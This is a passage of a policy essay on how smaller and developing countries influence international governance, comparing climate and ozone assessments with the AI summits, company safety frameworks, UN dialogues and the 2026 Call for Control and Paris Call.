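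The main count is also generous because it places all of Asia except Japan in the Global South, including Singapore, South Korea and Saudi Arabia. Thirteen of the new authors work at Saudi institutions, but only five are Saudi citizens. Standring used the World Bank's income groups instead and found that low and lower-middle income countries supplied only 14% of the sixth report's authors. Much of the rise therefore came from countries that were becoming richer and building up their own science.

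*Who participates in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and why* (Ho-Lem, Zerriffi and Kandlikar, 2011) found that 45% of countries had no author in any of the panel's first four reports. Income, population, university education and use of English all helped to predict how many authors a country had. English-speaking developing countries had 2.5 times as many authors as other developing countries. African countries had more authors than their wealth and size would suggest, while the small island states of Oceania were the most under-represented group.

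### Whether the new authors changed the reports

There is little research on whether wider authorship changed what the reports contain. Comparing early and late reports wouldn't settle the question, because the science and the politics changed over the same thirty years. Authors from developing countries are also scarcest in the working group on physical science, where nationality is least likely to affect an author's conclusions.

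The best evidence concerns governments' comments on drafts. Crippa and Bayer (2026) studied the latest summary on cutting emissions and found that a section's authors were more likely to accept a comment from their own country's government. They also ran an experiment and gathered qualitative evidence, and they conclude that shared nationality can bias a report. The pattern in the comments alone might only mean that a government and its scientists read the same studies and make the same points. If Crippa and Bayer are right, a country with no authors has no part in the drafting, and its comments are also less likely to be accepted. This is a slight concern for the AI Safety Report, since about two-thirds of its writers work in Britain or the United States.

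Being included in an assessment doesn't guarantee being heard, either. *Adverse Climate*, written by contributors to the sixth climate report, describes barriers that kept colleagues from the Global South from participating fully. The Intercept (2022) reported that Yamina Saheb, who joined the IPCC in 2019, was stunned by how it treated researchers from these countries. Many authors who count as Southern also trained in the North, which makes them less likely to bring a different view of the problem. Corbera and colleagues examined the CVs of contributors to the fifth climate assessment's report on cutting emissions and found that the United States and Britain had trained more of them than any other country.

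Some people value diverse authors mainly because governments will then accept the result. One contributor told Standring and Lidskog (*(How) Does Diversity Still Matter for the IPCC?*, 2021) that half a dozen white European men could write a good climate report, but it would have a fraction of the impact. On this view, the new authors could have greatly increased the reports' impact even if they didn't change the text.

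### Line-by-line approval

Governments also control the text directly. Scientists write the long chapters, which governments accept as a whole, but diplomats approve the short summary line by line. The scientists attend these sessions and can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters. In theory, this makes it hard for any government to disown a finding it has approved.

Large developing countries have used this power effectively. In Berlin in 2014, several of them objected to figures that grouped countries by income and showed how fast emissions were growing in the middle groups. They feared that others would use the figures to demand emissions cuts from them. The figures were removed from the summary but remained in the full report. Small islands have few diplomats to send, so they have to rely on allies.

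Approval also gives governments ways to delay. For much of 2025, they failed to agree on when the seventh report should appear. Mohite (2025), in *Between urgency and inclusion*, interprets the dispute as being about fairness and representation, since a tight schedule is hardest on countries with few scientists. A former author told Carbon Brief that certain countries were using the delay to reduce the influence of climate science on decisions. Both can be true, because a government that wants delay for other reasons can still argue for it on grounds of fairness.

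### The 1.5°C target

Small island states wanted a stricter limit on warming than the 2°C most large countries favoured, because 2°C would put some of their territory under water. The Alliance of Small Island States had negotiated as a bloc since 1990. In 2009 it made 1.5°C its main demand, as did a new forum of vulnerable countries that the Maldives helped to start, according to the India Foundation. India and the other large emerging economies were more concerned at the time with keeping rich and poor countries' obligations separate.

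| Date | What happened | Level of influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2009 | Small islands take part in the climate talks as a bloc | Being present |
| 2009–2010 | They demand 1.5°C; governments adopt 2°C but promise to review whether it should be lower | Setting the agenda |
| 2015 | The Paris Agreement aims for "well below" 2°C and for "efforts" towards 1.5°C | Changing a text and having it adopted |
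| 2015 | The same conference asks the IPCC for a special report on 1.5°C | Setting the agenda |
| 2018 | 91 authors finish the report, and governments approve the summary in South Korea | None yet for the islands |
| 2019 | Britain sets a legal target of net zero emissions by 2050 | Changing what a country does, though not one of the largest emitters |
| 2021 | Governments in Glasgow repeat the 1.5°C goal and cite the cuts it requires | Having a text adopted |

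The IPCC's *Global Warming of 1.5°C* found that 1.5°C of warming would destroy 70–90% of warm-water coral reefs, while 2°C would destroy almost all. To stay at 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, the world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 and reach net zero around 2050.

The target was already in the treaty when the IPCC began work on its special report, so the report can't have put it there. Earlier science helped, including a two-year dialogue between experts and negotiators that found 2°C too risky to treat as a safe limit. Bargaining helped at least as much. The islands could shame larger countries in a forum that works by consensus, and in return for the target they accepted that the treaty's article on climate damage would give them no basis for compensation claims. The large emitters also gave up little by agreeing to "pursuing efforts",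 a phrase about as loosely binding as "where practicable" in a technical standard.

Authorship seems to have mattered very little. Tuvalu and the Marshall Islands were among the most prominent campaigners, and neither appears in Tandon's list of countries with authors up to 2023. They got expert help from sympathetic researchers abroad, such as those at Climate Analytics in Berlin. This is encouraging for a country without AI researchers of its own, provided it can find outsiders willing to work on its question.

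The report set out a timetable for a goal that had been a slogan. Before Paris, few modellers had studied how to stay below 1.5°C, and the request for the report gave them a reason to. Days after publication, the British government asked its climate advisers whether the findings should change its long-term target of an 80% cut in emissions. They recommended net zero, and Parliament made it law in June 2019. These documented steps are better evidence of influence than anything available so far for either AI assessment, though large climate protests that spring must have made the vote easier.

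The large emitters changed much less. Two months after their diplomats had approved the summary, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a UN conference "welcome" the report. World emissions from fossil fuels were higher in 2024 than in 2018, and 2024 was the first year to be about 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times, although the target refers to a longer average. Emissions might have grown faster without the target, which probably contributed to some investment in clean energy. But while the islands got nearly all the formal commitments they asked for, only a small part of the intended effect on the climate has followed.

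### Why ozone was easier

Refrigerators and spray cans once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that destroy the ozone layer. In 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica, governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs. Countries have since stopped making almost all of the gases it controls.

A scientific assessment plausibly changed the behaviour of DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In early March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the science didn't justify drastic cuts. On 15 March a panel of more than 100 scientists, led by NASA, reported that ozone was thinning over the populated northern half of the world too. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. But CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue and it expected to sell the substitutes, so it could give them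 up more easily than an oil company could give up oil in response to a climate report.

Scientists from a few rich countries wrote most of the early ozone assessments, and countries still agreed on a treaty. This counts against the idea that an assessment needs wide participation to have influence. Developing countries had to be won over in other ways. The protocol gave them ten extra years to comply, and India and China stayed out until rich countries agreed in 1990 to a fund that would pay for the switch to other chemicals. Both countries expected to build hundreds of millions of refrigerators, so the treaty couldn't work without them. This potential production gave them bargaining power that a country like Tuvalu didn't have.

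### What carries over to AI

AI, like the chemicals that deplete ozone, has few producers. A handful of companies could adopt a safety practice within months, whereas cutting carbon emissions means changing power stations, cars and farms everywhere. But frontier models have no safer substitute that sells just as well. The ozone experience may therefore apply best to narrow demands that cost a developer little, such as repairing a known fault in one language. It gives much less reason to expect that a developer would agree to slow down or withhold a profitable model.

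AI models change too quickly for AI panels to work at the climate panel's pace. The 1.5°C report came 34 months after the Paris request, longer than the AI Safety Report took to go from the Bletchley summit to its second edition. AI panels also can't wait three decades for poorer countries to build up their research. They could copy a cheaper measure from the seventh climate report, where a programme run partly by ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, is paying for 57 assistants to support chapter leaders from developing countries. Within weeks, an assistant who reads drafts and finds local studies would be useful to a nominee from a small ministry.

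Secrecy is a harder problem. Anyone with the right instruments can sample the air. In 2018 American scientists noticed that a banned CFC was declining more slowly than expected, and monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the excess to eastern China, where emissions then fell. A middle power can test an AI model once it is public, but it has no comparable way to detect what a company has found in a model it hasn't released.

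The island states could also ask for a specific number. Everyone measures warming in degrees, so a diplomat from Tuvalu could demand a limit of 1.5°C and anyone could check the result. AI has no agreed unit of harm. Incident counts depend on who reports them, and test scores depend on which test the developer picked. Countries outside the frontier could ask the UN Panel to help define a few measures, such as the gap between a model's safety in Swahili and in English. For now, the closest thing to a common unit may be the severity scale that Anthropic and other American companies began drafting after the June halt.

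## The AI summits: what changed when the host changed

Hosting a summit gives a country outside the frontier a good chance to set the agenda, the second of the five levels of influence. Neither the United States nor China has hosted any of the AI summits so far. The hosts chose different themes, so comparing their summits gives some idea of how much a host can change.

### Who came and who signed

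| Summit | Chairs | Signatories of the main text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Britain | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | Signed both | Signed neither |
| Paris, February 2025 | France and India | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Refused | Signed |
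| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Signed | Signed |

Britain called the first summit to find "next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries that attended. On the second day a smaller group met ten AI companies to discuss safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU in that group, but not China or any African or Latin American country.

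The same ten countries and the EU, a group Britain had chosen, signed the leaders' declaration at Seoul six months later. South Korea's President Yoon and Britain's Prime Minister Sunak hosted the leaders' session online, according to The Korea Herald's *AI Seoul Summit adopts declaration on safe, innovative, inclusive AI*. Ministers from a wider group, including India, Indonesia and the three African countries that had been at Bletchley, signed a longer statement the next day.

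France hosted a much broader summit, with participants from over 100 countries. The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement, ThePrint reported. Their reasons seem to have been nearly opposite. A British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't sufficiently address national security, while the American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety.

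Both countries signed in New Delhi. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a later total of 91 countries and organisations. On the embassy's list, 31 countries had signed none of the earlier texts, among them Bangladesh, Bolivia, Ethiopia and Fiji. The list also includes Iran and Israel, Russia and Ukraine, and Cuba and the United States, which suggests that the declaration probably requires little of its signatories.

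Eighteen countries signed at all four summits, if the ministers' statement counts for Seoul. Neither frontier country is among them, because China did not sign in Seoul and the United States did not sign in Paris. Both signed at Bletchley and New Delhi, but those two texts have very little in common.

### What the declarations say

The table compares four summit documents on five subjects. The documents are *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the ministers' statement in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the Paris statement as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), and the New Delhi declaration.

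| | Bletchley | Seoul (ministers) | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier risk | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm", especially through cyberattacks and biotechnology | Adds help with chemical weapons, evading human oversight, and models that copy themselves | Risks to "information integrity" only | None |
| Testing | Developers should test; governments should build tools and expertise | Credible outside evaluations; shared test data; work on risk thresholds | None, apart from funding for audits | A voluntary library of tools and benchmarks |
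| Access | Bridging the digital divide | Computing and other resources for small firms and universities | First on the list of priorities | The first theme, with a voluntary charter on spreading AI |
| Development | Help for developing countries to build capacity | Joint research and training with developing countries | Capacity-building; a platform for public-interest AI | Skills, growth and social good |
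| Languages | None | Test methods should consider linguistic diversity | Linguistic diversity, in a list of concerns | None |

The Seoul statement goes furthest on risk. Ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Countries from the Global South signed the statement. It also contains the clause on languages, which is close to what the imagined country of eight million wanted from its standards committee. So a text can cover both severe risk and poorer countries' concerns, at least when it doesn't require anyone to pay for either.

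The Paris summit's statement dropped most of the risk language. It praises the earlier summits and "notes" the companies' voluntary commitments, but does not mention thresholds, weapons or loss of control. France added energy and jobs instead. It also launched a coalition on AI's environmental effects with 91 partners, including 37 technology companies but only ten countries, according to the French ecology ministry's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025).

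One Paris initiative left little in the final text despite a long consultation. Singh and Verdier, in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, describe a working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups, which they led for India and France. It met for seven months to map who governs what in AI. Three days before the summit, a draft in the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) still said that participants had "worked towards a mapping" of AI governance. In the final version, participants only take note of discussions in other forums.

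India organised its summit around seven themes, from skills to energy efficiency, so it kept at least one French addition. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times. It never uses the words "risk" or "safety", though one of the seven themes is "Secure and Trusted AI". More surprisingly for the first summit in the Global South, it doesn't mention developing countries by name, or human rights, or the United Nations. The Paris statement had mentioned all three and backed the planned UN Panel and Global Dialogue. Leaving out the UN may have made it easier to sign for the United States, which voted against appointing the Panel that same month.

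The wording was ready well before the leaders arrived. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a version that the Council of the EU sent to its members on 10 February, is almost identical to the final text. Any government that influenced the wording did so earlier, and the many countries that signed for the first time may have had little chance to.

### The promises companies made at Seoul

The strongest case that the summits changed what developers do rests on promises made in Seoul. Sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the Paris summit. Each framework would set out the level of risk the company considered intolerable and how it would stay below that level. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the strictest promise, which was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards couldn't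 keep the risk low enough. Four more companies joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an American research group that tests frontier models.

Twelve of the twenty had published a framework by late 2025. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its own devices. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that had published nothing: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu from China, Inflection from the United States, Mistral from France, and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Mistral, France's best-known AI company, missed the deadline, which was the summit that France hosted.

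The Chinese companies that signed at Seoul didn't publish the documents they had promised. But seventeen Chinese developers made similar promises to each other at home in late 2024, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025). They agreed to define baselines for safety risk and manage risk throughout development, which suggests that such commitments had some appeal in China.

It's harder to say how much of this the hosts caused. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, points out that the Seoul promises drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. Those three would very likely have kept theirs anyway. The other nine published theirs after Seoul, and the timing suggests that the deadline worked, because Meta, Microsoft and Amazon released theirs in the days just before or during the Paris summit. South Korea's Naver published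 within a month of Seoul and may be the clearest case of a company that acted because its own government was the host.

But companies were under other pressure too. The EU was drafting its code of practice for general-purpose models, and the second draft already required a safety framework, so a large developer that expected to sell in Europe would soon have needed to write one anyway. My best guess is that the summit sped up the large American companies by some months and led a few smaller firms elsewhere to publish something they otherwise wouldn't have.

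Publishing a framework also does not by itself make a model safer. A week after Paris, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original sixteen companies, including Meta and xAI, had not met every part of their promise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, partly taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low. They accept that this may be natural in a young field, but they found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word. The thresholds are also weak limits because each company defines and measures its own and can rewrite them.

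The promises may matter more for the laws governments have since built on them. Stelling and colleagues note that new laws increasingly refer to these frameworks in their reporting requirements. If so, Britain and South Korea had real influence, because they got other developers to adopt a practice that lawmakers could then write into law. The content still came from the frontier companies, since three leading developers were already following the practice.

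### The New Delhi promise on languages

AI companies made a different kind of promise at New Delhi, about data on how people use AI and about languages. For the language part, companies and governments are to develop "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for evaluating AI in under-represented languages and cultures, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*.

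India deserves some credit for getting this onto the agenda. The Bletchley declaration did not address languages, and the Seoul clause was about what governments and their safety institutes would do. But the New Delhi promise is about how effective AI systems are across languages. A company could keep it by checking whether its chatbot gives farmers good advice in Marathi, without ever checking whether its safeguards work in Marathi.

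It is unclear whether the companies have kept the promise, and its wording makes this hard to check. The Seoul companies had to publish a specific document by a set date, so anyone could see whether they had done it. The New Delhi text lets companies choose their own tools and methods. Developers also have commercial reasons to test in Hindi, so even an excellent Hindi benchmark would be weak evidence that the summit made a difference. It would be stronger evidence if a company began testing in a language with few paying customers.

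India probably cared at least as much about investment. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the summit had brought more than $250 billion in commitments to invest in infrastructure, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026). Some of that money was presumably already on its way, and the amounts announced at summits often shrink later. But if even a tenth of it is new, India will have gained more computing power than any declaration could have given it, though no say over how developers build their models.

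### Two readings of New Delhi

Supporters can say that the New Delhi summit finally turned the series towards what most countries need. A health ministry in Tanzania has more immediate use for affordable computing, trained staff and a model that works in Swahili than for a threshold on autonomous replication. Governments in the UN consultation put capacity-building first, and the New Delhi declaration deals mostly with access, skills and useful applications. Twelve African countries signed it, compared with seven at Paris and three at Bletchley.

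The text supports this reading less well than the guest list does. One passage of the Bletchley declaration already covered capacity-building, and Paris had made access its first priority. In the New Delhi declaration, governments mostly "take note" of voluntary charters, platforms and playbooks. It includes no sums of money or deadlines, so it gives a signatory such as Tanzania no commitment it could hold anyone to. Nigeria and South Africa, two of Africa's largest economies, had signed at Paris but aren't on the embassy's list for New Delhi.

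A government that read only the New Delhi declaration wouldn't learn that AI could cause a catastrophe. This is a loss, because the summits were the one place where heads of government regularly discussed these risks together, and ministers from small countries may not read a long scientific report on their own. The omission was also odd because the second International AI Safety Report had come out that same month.

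But India didn't start the decline in attention to severe risk, which was sharpest between Seoul and Paris. France was the main host in Paris, though India was co-chair and may have had some part in the drop. Governments in the Global South can also host summits without dropping the subject. Barbados and the UN held one specifically on AI safety in November 2026, as Global Issues reported. I find the critics' account of what the New Delhi text lacks more persuasive than their explanation for it.

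A third possibility is that India weakened the text to get more signatures. A host wants many countries to sign, above all the United States and China, and the easiest way to get them is to remove whatever any of them dislikes. Drezner would call the result a sham standard. But both frontier countries signed the Bletchley text, which mentioned catastrophic harm. Getting both to sign did not always require a weak text, though it may have by 2026.

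### How much the host explains

Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI* gives the simplest account: each summit reflected its host's character, with a focus on existential risk at Bletchley, innovation and security in Seoul, economic and social impact in Paris, and development and inclusion in New Delhi. This works as a rough guide to the themes, although the Bletchley declaration never uses the word "existential".

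National character does not explain this well, because the same country behaved differently at different times. The British government that refused to sign in Paris was a Labour one, which had replaced the Conservatives between the two summits. France played down severe risk in February 2025, then in November 2026 gathered governments and companies behind the Paris Call and its request for tests of misuse and loss of control. Governments, events and the models had changed, but neither country's character had.

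The most important change was probably in Washington, where President Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit. In those weeks, many politicians also concluded from DeepSeek's R1 model that China was catching up, which made it harder to argue for caution. Any host in February 2025 would have struggled to get the American delegation to accept a strong text on frontier risk. But the Paris working group had begun months before, and the draft of 7 February already lacked such a text, so France may have wanted something else from the start.

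Comparing Britain with South Korea is a little more informative, since their summits were only six months apart and no government had changed in Washington, London or Seoul. South Korea's clearest addition was to make innovation and inclusivity equal goals with safety. Ramage (2024), in *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*, describes South Korea as an important facilitator, which seems about right. It kept the talks going, broadened them and brought in two of its own companies, Naver and Samsung. But Britain co-hosted the summit, so the passages on safety can't be credited to South Korea alone, and perhaps those on inclusivity can't either.

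The larger difference between the two is what they built. Britain left Bletchley with a mandate for the safety report and an institute with money and technical staff, and both outlasted the change of theme. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported an agreement at Seoul to connect such institutes, and the resulting network still exists. These bodies kept working on frontier risk while the summit declarations shifted to other subjects. A future host that cares about a subject may achieve more by funding a permanent office than by negotiating over a paragraph in a declaration.

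All of this rests on four summits, two of them co-chaired. The host, the American government and the technology often changed together, and with so few cases their effects can't be separated. Declarations are also an incomplete record of a summit. Chesterman notes that many attendees thought the Paris summit was closer to a trade show than a forum on managing AI, a view that its statement on inclusion and sustainability doesn't reflect.

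### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland has chosen a middle course for its summit, which takes place on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Its two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity for everyone and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. This puts "safe" back in the official aims. Swiss officials told ThePrint in June 2026 that they also want to stress international law and fundamental rights, which the New Delhi declaration left out. The government's delegate for the event is Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025.

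The Swiss began collecting ideas early. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) summarises a closed roundtable and 55 written submissions, which fed into a planning meeting in Bern in April 2026. More public consultations are due before the summit. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the government expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs and will accept sponsors, but their money won't affect the agenda or the political outcome. That rule is sensible because the companies the summit will discuss could easily afford to fund it.

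Some Swiss politicians want much more than a balanced theme. Andrey (2026), a Green member of parliament, calls in *Parldigi direkt* for an international framework for extreme risks, similar to the frameworks for nuclear energy, large banks, and dangerous chemicals and pathogens. He also wants independent testing, because developers still mostly check their own models, and suggests that a Swiss cybersecurity institute could do some of it. Members of every party group in parliament have backed a motion for greater ambition and funding, and the government now recommends accepting it. A testing body would at least give Switzerland something that lasts beyond the summit.

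If the Geneva text returns to severe risk, Switzerland will deserve only part of the credit. The June halt and the Paris Call have already moved the subject back up the agenda, and many possible hosts would have noticed. A better sign of Swiss influence would be something that only Switzerland had pushed for, such as a testing role for its own institutes or a permanent office in Geneva that carries work from one summit to the next. The Swiss minister Albert Rosti has said he wants "stable and effective processes" for international dialogue, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). Without such a process, it will be free to start again with its own theme.

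## United Nations talks and declarations by groups of countries

The UN General Assembly can set up talks that continue under different chairs, whereas a summit host chooses the theme of only one meeting. In 2024 the frontier countries led the Assembly's two resolutions on AI, and most other governments supported the resolutions. By autumn 2026, countries outside the frontier were writing most new declarations on AI safety, and neither the US nor the Chinese government was signing them.

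### From two resolutions to a standing dialogue

The Assembly adopted the American resolution on 21 March 2024, with more than 120 co-sponsors. In it, governments urged each other not to use AI systems that conflict with human rights law. The Chinese resolution, on capacity-building in developing countries, followed on 1 July with more than 140 co-sponsors, according to Mills's *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (2026). Neither resolution is binding. Co-sponsors usually add their names to a draft that another country wrote, so the long lists are evidence that many countries supported the resolutions, but not that they influenced the wording.

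Sweden and Zambia led the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, a set of non-binding promises about digital technology that governments adopted in September 2024. They included a promise to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The UN General Assembly created both by resolution in August 2025, after talks led by Spain and Costa Rica. The United States let the resolution pass by consensus but spoke out in the Security Council a month later, the day before the dialogue's official launch, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

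The Dialogue therefore exists because countries outside the frontier kept supporting the idea while the United States turned against it, which is an example of setting the agenda, the second level of influence. The timetable also helps small delegations a little, because one trip can cover two meetings. The resolution, as quoted in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), schedules the Geneva session alongside ITU's yearly AI summit and the following session alongside a UN forum on science and technology.

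### The first Global Dialogue

The Geneva sessions covered AI's opportunities and effects, the divide between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. Tanner and colleagues report that the United States sent Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

Governments didn't negotiate a closing text. The co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The UN Innovation Network lists the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence":

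- AI could do a lot for development if countries weigh its benefits against its risks and build capacity.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring everyone together.

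Most governments could have agreed to all four in 2024, and none is specifically about frontier models. The co-chairs alone are also responsible for the summary, so they could include a small country's point without asking permission, but no government has to stand by it.

The co-chairs wrote that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an EJIL: Talk! article by legal scholars, concludes from delegations' statements that governments are divided over the need for an approach based on human rights. It found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement from the Group of 77 and China, or in those from Japan and Türkiye. The EU, Australia and Uruguay did mention human rights.

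This conclusion may be too strong. Leaving human rights out of a short speech hardly makes Japan an opponent of them, and all these countries had accepted the human rights language of the March 2024 resolution. Uruguay had spoken for the Group of 77 only a month earlier, and its own statement went further than the group's. A group of more than 130 countries tends to leave out whatever a few members dislike, and a text for 193 countries will have the same problem.

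The next Dialogue will have to produce such a text. Its co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the text will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact that September. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* notes that the text won't be binding.

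Even so, agreeing on a text is much harder than summarising a discussion. Suppose Kenya proposes that developers should test their models in every language in which they sell them. In Geneva, the co-chairs could have reported that some delegations wanted this. In New York, an American delegate who opposed it could ask to add "where appropriate", or hold out until Kenya dropped the proposal to save another paragraph. The Center on International Cooperation similarly observes that the forum's wide membership gives it legitimacy but also pulls it towards the lowest common denominator. South Korea has useful experience from co-hosting the 2024 summit, where ministers agreed on the strongest language on severe risk in the summit series, though only 27 countries and the EU had to accept it.

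Tanner and colleagues report that experts who discussed the Geneva meeting at a closed forum in July were mildly positive about it. More than one thought it was the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape the direction of AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in September without cooperation between the United States and China on specific issues.

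### The Call for Control

The main initiative that September came from a group of leaders acting outside the Assembly's formal procedures. On 21 September, as governments gathered in New York, Norway and Finland issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland's office published. The signatories made three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by experts with enough access to assess the risks.
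2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution". It would set standards, enable verification, and call states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

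The signatories address the first demand, for mandatory testing, to companies and don't promise any laws of their own. Testing is mandatory only if somebody can punish a company for skipping it. The second demand is the clearest offer to poorer countries, because a shared testing service would be very valuable to a government that can't afford a laboratory, if somebody paid for it. The third is more ambitious than anything in the summit declarations, but the word "explore" doesn't commit anyone to a date, and the leaders don't define the thresholds.

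Leaders of 20 states and the President of the European Commission were the first to sign. Eleven of the states are European, including Iceland and Moldova. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. None of the first signatories was from Latin America or the Caribbean. Global Issues quotes the UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill as saying that 32 states and the Commission had signed by 20 November. Neither frontier country has signed.

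Thirty-two states are about a sixth of the UN's membership, but if the signatories ever want to make companies comply, the size of their markets will matter more than how many of them there are. Of the countries LaForge and Orr wanted in their coalition, only South Africa and eight EU members were among the first signatories. The Commission's signature may matter more than most of the others because the Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. It could make part of the first demand a condition for selling in Europe without waiting for the UN.

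Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) accepts that the statement is "just a call to action", but sees it as a promising sign that middle powers are building the networks they need to coordinate. It also notes that Britain was missing. Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised British leadership on a global AI agreement in his speech to the General Assembly, so indifference probably had little to do with the absence.

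### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later, France got companies to sign as well. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), President Macron brought together about 50 people on 9 November, some by video. They included the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, the US Treasury secretary, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The meeting ended with a declaration, the Paris Call.

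The developers promised to tell the public about their systems' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to let qualified independent experts evaluate them. They also promised to build ways to interrupt a system and to strengthen their internal oversight. Together with governments and researchers, they agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating risks, covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Non-sensitive test results are to go into a public repository in a standard format. Governments promised to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm.

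Reports of how many signed differ a good deal:

| Date | Governments | Companies | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November, at the meeting | Nine leaders, including Macron, and the US Treasury secretary | 7 | ABC Color |
| 9 November, signatories | 6 states | 10 | BetaKit |
| 20 November, signatories | 17 states | 10 developers | Global Issues |
| 23 November, signatories | 18 heads of state and government | 11 "AI leaders" | allAfrica |

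These numbers can be reconciled. Seven companies attended, and at least three others signed without being there. Eleven more states joined in the following days. The last row is Macron's own count of individual leaders. Finland's president and prime minister had both signed the Call for Control, so if they both signed here too, 18 leaders would represent 17 states. Another government could also have joined over the weekend. Similarly, the eleventh AI leader could be a second signatory from one company or the leader of a company that joined over the weekend.

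BetaKit names the first six states as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Britain, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United States took part in the meeting but weren't on that list. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed afterwards that states could take different approaches to overseeing models. Burnham offered the expertise of the British AI Security Institute and said he would make AI a leading priority of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. China's government, Google and Meta didn't sign.

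Libnanews reports that the French communiqué has no timetable or penalties. The Seoul promises came with a deadline, so the Paris ones are weaker in this respect. The repository could partly make up for this, because anyone will be able to see whether results appear in it. How much it helps will depend largely on who decides which results are sensitive. A developer that finds its model explaining cyberattacks in Swahili has a good reason to keep the result private until it has fixed the fault, but a weaker reason afterwards.

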